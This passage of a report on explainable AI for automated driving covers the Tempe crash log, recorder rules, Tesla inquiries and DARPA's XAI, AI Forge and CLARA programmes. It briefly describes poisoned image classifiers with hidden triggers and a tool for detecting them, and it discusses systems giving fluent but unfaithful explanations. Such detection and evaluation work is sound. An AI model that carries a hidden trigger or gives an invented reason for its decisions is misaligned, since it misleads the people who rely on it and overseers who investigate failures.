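In StarCraft, explanations helped people handle situations where the AI fails, and CW-Net's concept scores helped people predict a car's behaviour during surprising events. But in Bansal's experiments, explanations made many of the AI's mistakes more convincing. The tasks differed in several ways that could account for the different results.

The StarCraft players learned a rule about when the AI fails and could test it in the next wave. The highlighted words in a beer review only supported one answer, and readers had no sign that it might be wrong unless they redid the whole task.

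How easily people can check the AI's answer seems to matter a great deal. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This fits the book reviews, where people could see most of the mistakes, and Kaufman's videos, where a glance at the road was enough to check. The effort of correcting an error also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

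The StarCraft players also studied the explanations between games, when nothing else needed their attention. A driver has to read while the car is moving, and the drivers in Wang's simulator may have reacted more slowly when they had more information. This demand on attention is hard to measure. In a pilot with two people, *MRDrive* (2026) used pupil size, which tends to grow with mental effort. Both people's pupils widened during dangerous moments that the car explained, but danger can also widen pupils, so researchers have to compare the same events with and without a message.

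A fall in interventions is just as hard to interpret, because people may have learned when to intervene or may have stopped checking. Comparing interventions when the system is right and when it is wrong can help distinguish the two. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), participants could correct a model's concept scores by hand. Lay participants made fewer corrections over time when the scores were right, but continued to make about two per case when the scores were wrong. This pattern suggests learning, whereas an equal fall in both cases would have made complacency the more likely explanation.

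Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) that explanations added to opaque models create trust without understanding, and that experts should instead check what the system does. Bansal's results support this, at least for explanations of single answers. But people in the Oregon State study found many more flaws when they worked through explanations methodically, which is itself a way of checking the system.

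When the car brakes for a shadow but displays "Braking for the parked van", the false explanation would seem right to anyone who looked at the road, because the van is there. A researcher could measure how much the message misleads people by giving it to one group and the faithful explanation to another, then showing both groups a dark shadow on an empty road and counting how many people in each group expect the car to brake.

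## Using explanations in approval and after an accident

SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a guide to crash recorders, points out that the driving system may hold the only record of a crash. What investigators can learn then depends on what the system recorded, and a modular system gives them far more readable information than an end-to-end policy does.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

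On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modular system with a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's log to reconstruct how the software had classified the pedestrian. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

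| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
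| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Without them, it could not calculate a direction of travel, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. When the classification stayed the same briefly, the software predicted that the object would follow its lane. Neither prediction allowed for someone walking across the lanes.

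The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. A rule meant to prevent needless hard braking then delayed the brakes for a second without alerting the safety driver. The car was still travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) just before it hit the pedestrian.

The log also shows how much time the software wasted. Uber had limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, building up by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Full braking therefore took 1.4 seconds to reach. From 20 metres per second, the car would cover 25.7 metres in that time and slow to 15.1 metres per second, and stopping from there would take another

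15.1² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 16.3 metres

Driving the total of 42 metres at the original speed takes 2.1 seconds. The system had been tracking the pedestrian for 3.5 seconds before its last chance to stop in time.

These were specific faults that Uber could repair. It changed the software to keep an object's history when the classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision.

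The log did not explain everything. It recorded that the classification kept changing, but not what in the sensor data made it change. NTSB could check the car's speed and movement against data from Volvo's own recorders, but only Uber's system recorded the classifications. NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's distraction by a phone, and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. The safety driver reported using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that nobody had touched it for 19 minutes.

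### The same crash with an end-to-end policy

If an end-to-end policy had been driving and had planned a new path ten times a second, its log for the same period would hold 56 paths. An investigator could find when the waypoints first moved closer together, but the log would have no classifications to read beside them.

If the planned paths barely changed until the last second, the image encoder may have failed to pick out a person in a dark coat, or the later layers may not have used that information. These faults need different repairs. To tell them apart, the investigator could train a probe to detect pedestrians in other night scenes and apply it to this one, then erase the pedestrian from the image and see whether the planned path changes. Adding a crosswalk to the image would test whether the policy yields only at marked crossings.

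An end-to-end policy might not have failed here. It has no classifications to change, so it could not have lost the pedestrian's history the way Uber's software did. But if it had failed, investigators would have needed experiments, and the right records to run them, to find the fault. They could not have found it by reading a table for an afternoon.

### What the car has to record

| Record | Why a replay needs it |
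|---|---|
| Sensor data as the network received it, with exact times | Compression can blur or remove a faint pedestrian |
| Speed, route and other inputs | The plan may depend on these more than on the images |
| Version of the network, its software and its settings | An update can change the decision |
| Random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices | Some models, such as Alpamayo, start each path from random values |
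| Internal state carried over from earlier moments | A network with memory can respond to something no longer in view |
| Planned path, and any stated reasoning, as first produced | Investigators can compare the replay with the original |
| Actions by people and backup systems | The car may not have followed the policy's plan, as when a backup system braked for the cyclist in the CW-Net tests |

Storage limits how much camera footage can be kept, but the footage from around a crash is small enough to store. Eight 1.2-megapixel cameras taking 30 pictures a second, at 1.5 bytes per pixel, produce 432 megabytes a second, or about 6 gigabytes in 14 seconds and 1.6 terabytes in an hour.

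A draft UN regulation on automated driving requires a recorder for such events. *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle-rules index GlobalAutoRegs, includes a correction proposed in April 2026 that would make images mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. That would have been just long enough to cover the Tempe crash, where the radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the recorder also stores when the system was switched on or off, and the vehicle's motion and sensor information during events such as collisions. If a vehicle brakes hard for a shadow and hits nobody, the recorder might not save any images.

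The recorded images may also be of lower quality than the ones the policy used. The abstract of a 2026 conference talk, Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation*, reports that regulators were still debating the resolution and that the recorder would probably store mainly camera images. An investigator could watch such a recording, but feeding it to the policy would not reliably reproduce the original decision. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* describes how the recorder's time-stamped flags can establish whether the system was in control and whether it asked a person to take over. Those facts may settle who was responsible for the driving, but they do not explain the policy's actions.

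### What a replay can prove

An investigator should first replay the decision with nothing changed. If the new path matches the logged one, the records are probably complete enough to start editing the scene. If it doesn't, the records are missing something. When only the random seed is missing, the investigator can run the policy many times. If it brakes too late in 40 of 1,000 runs, the policy had about a 4% chance of failing in that situation, though this can't show which of the 1,000 paths resembles the one the car followed.

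A replay with the pedestrian erased can show whether this version of the policy responded to the pedestrian in this scene, but not what would have happened if the car had responded sooner.

Finding out whether a different system would have prevented an accident requires simulating the scene. Volvo simulated the Tempe crash to find out whether its own emergency braking, which Uber's system had disabled, would have helped. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit the pedestrian at under 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a steady speed, and Volvo was assessing its own product.

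### Two investigations of Tesla

There is still little official documentation on end-to-end systems. The best recent documents concern Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Nebot and Berrio Perez describe as having been a single network since version 12.

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla with FSD engaged left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing someone inside. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary notice, states that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was traveling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) reports that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on, which was true but left out the override. An explanation of the policy's planned speed would not have explained the car's actual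 speed, because the driver was controlling it with the accelerator.

According to the headline of Condon's article, a human was steering the car, but NTSB's notice does not establish this. The street ended at a junction where the car had to turn right, but the car went straight. To find out whether the driver or the policy was steering, investigators need a record of each steering command and its source.

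The other case is an inquiry by NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, into crashes in glare, dust and other poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. Tesla estimated that a later update to the software that detects poor visibility might have affected three of them. Checking this counterfactual claim requires the recordings and both versions of the software. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, before version 12, so the nine incidents may well involve two quite different kinds of system.

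NHTSA also found crashes in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla could evidently supply some readable record of detections, which is useful, but for an end-to-end system somebody still has to show that the planned path depended on those detections.

### What the law asks for

| Rules | Reasons for single decisions | Records | Evidence of overall safety | Status in December 2026 |
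|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not for driving decisions | Not directly for cars | Not directly for cars | Law, but mostly indirect for vehicles |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | No | Yes | Yes | Not yet in force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | No | Through conditions and investigators' powers | Yes | Law, with the full scheme planned for 2027 |
| EU aviation guidance on machine learning | Partly, for the people using the system | Yes | Yes | Guidance, with detailed rules proposed |

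Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws from most of the Act, including Articles 13 and 14. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee and stop them. For vehicles, the European Commission only has to take such requirements into account when it writes new rules.

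Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation only of certain decisions that organisations make using AI in listed areas, such as hiring and credit. The organisation must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi cannot use this right to find out why the car failed to brake.

The UN regulation is much more directly relevant to cars. The UN's vehicle forum voted for it on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN News (2026) expected it to enter into force about a month later, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) is dated 30 July and gives countries six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

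Manufacturers will have to show that their systems drive at least as well as a competent human. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) quotes a co-chair of the drafting group as saying that the rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Recorder data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. This helps an independent investigator read the record but does not give them access to the network.

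Requirements specific to end-to-end systems may follow, but for now there is only a plan to discuss them. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the drafting group consider such requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of its paper. Japan was concerned that end-to-end systems give little insight into their decisions, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident.

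In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, without assigning blame, and makes it an offence for a company to withhold or falsify certain safety information. These provisions do not require a company to give a reason for each manoeuvre.

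Aviation guidance comes closest to requiring explanations. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), treats explainability as giving people understandable and reliable information about how a system produces its results, at a useful time and level of detail. Applicants should decide which outputs need explaining to the user and record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, so there is always a user to receive the explanation. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act.

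### Explanations inside a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. Explanations can be part of that evidence because they help a regulator judge whether test results will hold in untested conditions.

Suppose the maker of the car that brakes for shadows reports 1,000 drives past parked vans under cloud, with no needless hard stops. The maker can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, but only under cloud. If a counterfactual test shows that the car responds to shadows, the regulator has a reason to demand the same drives in sunshine. Similarly, a policy that yielded to every pedestrian at marked crossings might have been responding partly to the painted markings.

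This works only if the explanation is faithful. A regulator who accepted "it brakes for vans" would ask for tests with more vans.

### Whether statistics are enough

There is a good case for judging these systems by results alone. Regulators approve medicines that succeed in trials even when nobody fully understands how they work. A crash count is also harder to distort than an explanation, and seeing explanations can make people more willing to accept a system's mistakes.

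But fatal crashes are rare, so the count takes a long time to mean much. Assume that human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. The chance that an equally dangerous fleet has none in n miles is

e^(−n ÷ 100 million)

which falls to 5% only at about 300 million miles. Even a perfect record over the 200 million miles that Waymo reports would not be enough, and a major update replaces the policy that earned the record.

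Near misses are more common than crashes, so studying them gives results sooner. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission tested two warning measures on a set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better one, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, would rank a crash as more dangerous than a normal drive about 88% of the time. But any count is reliable only if reporting is complete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the regulator believes some may have gone unreported.

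Good overall safety statistics can also hide a particular fault. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had passed stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo considered the fix fully deployed, and that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 covering 2,895 vehicles. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so crash statistics would have missed the problem. Counting the incidents showed that the fix might not have worked, but engineers need a correct diagnosis to write a better one.

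Statistics seem the right basis for deciding whether a fleet may drive, and explanations seem the right way to find what to repair. If a fleet has five fatal crashes in a billion miles where human drivers would have had ten, it should probably be allowed to drive. If two of the five crashes share a cause, finding and fixing it could prevent two more in the next billion miles.

Liability differs from approval because a court has to decide about one crash. Under some laws, the victim doesn't have to explain it. In Britain, a 2018 act makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible. The EU's new product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets a court presume a defect if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove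 and the claimant shows that it is likely.

Someone may still have to establish the cause of a crash, even if only to settle a dispute between the insurer and the manufacturer. US law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in a claim for damages, and public crash records may not be an adequate substitute. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much anyone can learn from the redacted federal files. An expert who has only the recorder's images can see that a car failed to brake, but also needs the network to test why.

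## What government-funded programmes tried and found

In 2016 DARPA called for proposals on AI that could explain itself to its users, and it funded the work from May 2017 to 2021 as the Explainable AI (XAI) programme. The programme comes closest to a test of the whole idea, because its teams had to build explanations and then find out whether they helped people. It produced Berkeley's written driving explanations, the StarCraft and after-action studies, and the discovery that an Amidar agent had memorised its moves.

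Under DARPA's definition, an explainable system must give its reasons, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, 2019). The last requirement is demanding because explaining one decision well does not meet it.

Early AI programs followed logical rules and could print the steps they had taken. According to Gunning and Aha, this did not meet users' needs, and the programs also worked poorly on complex real-world problems. DARPA therefore paid for research on the psychology of explanation as well as on software.

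### Eleven teams and three strategies

Eleven teams built systems. Five worked only on data analysis, such as helping an intelligence analyst decide which video clips to follow up. Three worked only on autonomous systems, and three worked on both.

DARPA sorted the methods of the teams it funded into three strategies. Deep explanation changes a deep network so that it learns features people can understand, or adds a part that generates explanations. The interpretable models strategy uses learning methods that produce more structured models, such as causal ones. In model induction, researchers experiment on an existing model from outside to infer an approximate, readable version of it. A concept bottleneck would fit under deep explanation, a decision tree that drives a car under interpretable models, and a surrogate under model induction.

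Some designs combined these approaches. At Oregon State University, programmers wrote an agent as an ordinary program but left some decisions open, and reinforcement learning trained a deep network to make each one. People could read the program and see which network had made a choice, but not why. The team therefore trained another network to describe each decision network with a few features, which experts then had to name. A wrong name would have been as misleading as a wrong name for a feature found by a sparse autoencoder.

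The Palo Alto Research Center worked on a simulated drone. Its display drew the flight on a map and divided it into segments that the system could explain one at a time, which is much easier to follow than a reason for every control command. The teams' first test problems for driving used recorded video, simulators and the engine of the game *Grand Theft Auto V*, so none involved a policy controlling a car on a real road.

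A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory served as the outside evaluator. The evaluation was only partly independent in the 18-month first phase, because the laboratory supplied a template but each team picked its own test problem and ran its own experiments.

The template compared four conditions: the system with its explanations, the same system without them, the system with parts of its explanations removed, and a leading system that could not produce explanations. The last condition is important because making a system explainable might make it perform worse, and comparing it only with the same system without explanations would not reveal this. But the template had no control group that saw an uninformative message of the same length as the explanation.

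### Two plans that DARPA gave up

Gunning and Aha's 2019 schedule for the DARPA programme ended with a final model of explanation. It also included a series of government evaluations in the 30-month second phase, on problems that the developers and the evaluator would choose. In a 2021 retrospective, Gunning and colleagues report that DARPA dropped the shared test problems it had planned for the teams, and that a computational model of explanation proved out of reach.

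Explanation methods are very hard to compare unless teams test them on the same problems. Suppose one team's saliency maps raise people's scores by 10 points in a strategy game, and another team's written reasons raise them by 5 points on questions about photographs. The whole difference may come from the tasks. A team that picks its own problem can also pick one that suits its method, perhaps without meaning to.

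A computational model might have predicted which explanation would help which person. A developer could have used it to screen thousands of messages for the shadow-braking car overnight, then tested only the best few on people. The psychology team did produce a diagram of how explanation works, with a way to measure each step. It shows an explanation changing the user's mental model, which affects how well the user does the task and whether the user trusts the system when that trust is warranted. The diagram helps researchers decide what to measure, but developers still have to find out by experiment which explanation works.

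### What the user studies found

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's slides from July 2021, lists 12,700 participants in the programme's user studies. About 10,800 worked through an experiment on their own, for example on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, and researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call. The total combines many experiments on different tasks, so no single finding is based on all 12,700 participants.

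Explanations improved people's performance only on tasks that were hard enough for them to need help. This is partly because easy tasks leave little room for improvement. If people already predict a car's behaviour correctly 98% of the time, an explanation can raise their accuracy by at most two percentage points.

Turek also reports that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were especially useful in unusual cases. Some of the experiments by Bansal and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because the AI's mistakes were harder to spot in those. Turek gives no effect sizes. Some of these lessons may also predate the later evaluations, because Turek cites a May 2019 report on the first phase beside them.

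The effort of interpreting an explanation could also hinder people's performance, as it may have done for the drivers in Wang's simulator.

People preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that preference does little to show whether the explanations helped. Trust rose further when users could also give the system advice. In Berkeley's driving work, people gave the system rules in words, and it changed its behaviour to follow them. Turek calls such systems the counterpart of explainable ones, since they take in explanations instead of producing them.

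Advice would be useful in the car that brakes for shadows. A passenger can do nothing with the knowledge that it does this, but if they could say "Don't brake for shadows" and the car then stopped doing so, they would have good reason to trust it more. Turek reports that advice improved safety as well as trust. But the added trust is deserved only if the policy follows the meaning of the words. This needs testing, because the driving model ORION planned a shorter path when its text was nonsense.

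Rutgers University, working with GE Healthcare, ran a more specialised study with radiologists. An algorithm looked for collapsed lungs in medical images, and software chose examples from the algorithm's training data to teach the radiologists how it decided. They could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could diagnose the condition, which suggests that they had learned something about the algorithm, probably including some of its mistakes. However, Turek does not compare them with radiologists who saw no examples, and the result does not show that the radiologists would treat patients better.

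### A chart with no measurements

DARPA started the programme with a chart that ranked deep learning highest for performance and lowest for explainability, with decision trees the other way round. Gunning and Aha describe the tension between performance and explainability as seemingly inherent, but they call the chart notional, meaning that it illustrates an idea rather than plotting measurements. Turek's slides add the programme's new techniques to the chart, which is still labelled notional.

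Turek's numerical evidence that explanation need not reduce performance comes from Guided Zoom, a technique for distinguishing very similar things, such as two variants of an aircraft. It finds the parts of a picture that a classifier relied on and compares them with the evidence the classifier used in training. If they do not match, it can correct the first answer. The table shows the share of pictures each version classified correctly.

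| Pictures | Ordinary network | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

Out of 1,000 bird pictures, the ordinary network gets 177 wrong and Guided Zoom gets 150 wrong. This useful gain shows that a method invented to explain a network can also improve its accuracy. But the chart is about replacing an opaque model with a readable one, and Guided Zoom leaves the network as hard to read as before.

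Evidence on whether readable models perform worse is mixed. Concept bottleneck models lost no accuracy on knee X-rays but lost some on bird images, and small readable policies could play Pong but failed at Seaquest. The loss in performance seems to depend on the task and on how much of the system has to be readable, so a single curve relating performance to readability for all of machine learning is probably wrong.

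The chart also leaves out faithfulness. A developer could show a fluent but invented reason on the shadow-braking car's screen without making the car drive any worse, and would appear to have avoided the trade-off.

### What left the laboratory

The programme's clearest practical success may be a tool that helps engineers detect poisoned image classifiers. A classifier is poisoned if someone has tampered with its training so that a particular mark in a picture, called a trigger, makes it give a wrong answer. A team at Carnegie Mellon University built the tool, which generates altered pictures to estimate what the trigger looks like. The user then picks out likely triggers and tests them on the classifier. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated detectors working alone.

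The tool also showed that people other than the attacker could exploit a poisoned classifier, because the attacker's exact trigger was unnecessary. This work succeeded under favourable conditions, since the user had time, could test each suspicion on the network itself, and was looking for a fault rather than for reassurance.

The team worked with TrojAI, a programme on poisoned models run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research funder. Of Turek's examples, that collaboration and the one with GE Healthcare come closest to practical use, and none of the examples is a vehicle or weapon in service. DARPA had also planned for the teams to deliver software libraries and toolkits that other researchers could build on.

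DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a notice from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, still described autonomous systems as unable to explain their decisions to users. This is weak evidence that the programme had failed, because the notice's wording closely resembles Gunning's 2017 update and may have been copied from older material. The programme's larger legacy is probably in research, where its experiments showed how to test explanations on people and how easily those tests can mislead.

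### AI Forge

DARPA returned to the subject in June 2026 with AI Forge, which it runs with the US National Science Foundation, in collaboration with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), lists interpretability as one of three research areas, alongside control of AI systems and resistance to attack. The work is publicly funded because these problems have no immediate commercial use, so companies neglect them.

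DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge*, sets five challenges in interpretability. For the first, researchers must identify which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision and predict how those mechanisms will behave under stress. DARPA criticises many current methods for showing only that a feature "mattered", which is a correlation. For a driving model, a team could start by switching off a feature and checking whether the braking changes, but it would also have to predict what the feature does in fog or at night.

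The second challenge is to trace the cause of failures that appear only after a long series of events, without access to the model's internals. Outside accident investigators often face the same problem. For example, a car might stop in a dangerous place because of a wrong turn it took ten minutes earlier, and a recorder that keeps only the last few seconds would miss that turn. DARPA asks for tools that keep verifiable records throughout.

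In the third, software has to produce explanations automatically for different kinds of user, with continual checks that they are true. DARPA warns that without these checks, automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust a system too much.

The fourth challenge is to explain whole sequences of actions by AI agents that set goals, make plans, use software tools and store memories. The fifth is to evaluate AI systems that do science beyond human expertise, which has little to do with explaining a vehicle's decisions.

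In its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected to spend between $750,000 and $3 million or more on each project, for up to a year. The first cycle had a limit of $1.5 million, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which operates the programme's website. Each university may submit one proposal. A council chooses some to present at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners, who negotiate contracts with Riverside Research, a research organisation. The programme supplies computing separately.

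Winning teams should publish their results under permissive open-source licences. That could matter a lot outside the military, because an accident investigator could then use a method without depending on the manufacturer's tools.

The request for information drew nearly 130 responses, according to DARPA, but there is no public sign that any project has begun. In August 2026 the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. GovSignals' *AI Forge* notes that the first cycle has since closed to applicants. By November the website listed challenges for a second cycle but had not announced an award. Some teams may be negotiating contracts, but there are no results to judge.

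The second cycle has nine challenges instead of 15, and only two concern interpretability. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists these as predicting emerging failures early enough for someone to act, and establishing what caused a failure and how to correct it. These goals are narrower and much closer to what an engineer or investigator needs.

### Joining networks to rules

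CLARA, a smaller DARPA programme, funds research on systems that combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions from explicit rules. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* reports awards of up to $2 million per project, for a 15-month first phase and an optional nine-month second phase. Some teams will develop the methods, and others will build a software library that lets the different systems work together. Proposals were due on 17 April 2026, so a project that started on schedule would still be in its first phase.

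DARPA again reasons from a trade-off, but a different one from that in the 2016 chart. Learned networks work on many kinds of problem but are hard to explain, while rule-based systems can be checked step by step but struggle with large or varied problems. This trade-off has better support, since readable policies do well on small tasks and usually fail on big ones.

In a simple system of this kind, a new version of the shadow-braking car might combine a network that estimates the probability that something solid is blocking the lane with a rule that brakes if the estimate is above 0.5. When the car meets a dark shadow, the network outputs 0.9 and the car brakes. The fact that 0.9 is above 0.5 fully explains the rule's decision. An engineer can see from this that the rule worked and the network did not, which narrows down the fault as a modular system's log would. But only a test on the network,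 such as erasing the shadow from its input, can show why it output 0.9.

Rules that need several facts are also exposed to several networks' mistakes. If a rule depends on three facts, and three networks each get theirs right 95% of the time, independently of one another, then all three facts are right only

0.95³ ≈ 86%

of the time. A proof that the rule is sound does not change that figure.

CLARA's example applications are military planning, medical decisions and supply chains. The EU's AITHENA project is about automated driving, which is closer to cars driven by end-to-end policies than the subject of either new American programme.

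### What funders asked for in 2016 and 2026

| | XAI | AI Forge, first cycle | CLARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main request | Explanations that let users understand a system and trust it appropriately | Causes of behaviour that operators can test and audit | Learned networks joined to rules, with logical explanations |
| Evidence of success | Experiments with users | Benchmarks and a demonstration | Comparison with leading systems, demonstrations and hackathons |
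| Length | Four years | One year per project | Up to two years per project |

In 2016, DARPA focused on the system's users and wanted to know whether explanations satisfied them, improved their mental models and helped them do their work. By 2026, it was asking for causes that someone else could check, and it treated a convincing explanation as a possible danger. This change seems right, because researchers had repeatedly found explanations over that decade that people liked but that turned out to be wrong.

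AI Forge's interpretability challenges call for explanations suited to each user's role, but not for experiments with users. Even a correct causal account of a network with 34 billion parameters might not help a safety driver who has two seconds to act. One year is also very little time to invent a method, check it against the network and test it on people. XAI's first phase took longer, and its aim was only to demonstrate the technology and run a first evaluation.

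Correcting errors has also become a higher priority. XAI's plan for measuring explanations marked the ability to identify and correct a system's mistakes as "extra credit". In AI Forge's second cycle, the main question about interpretability includes how to correct a failure.
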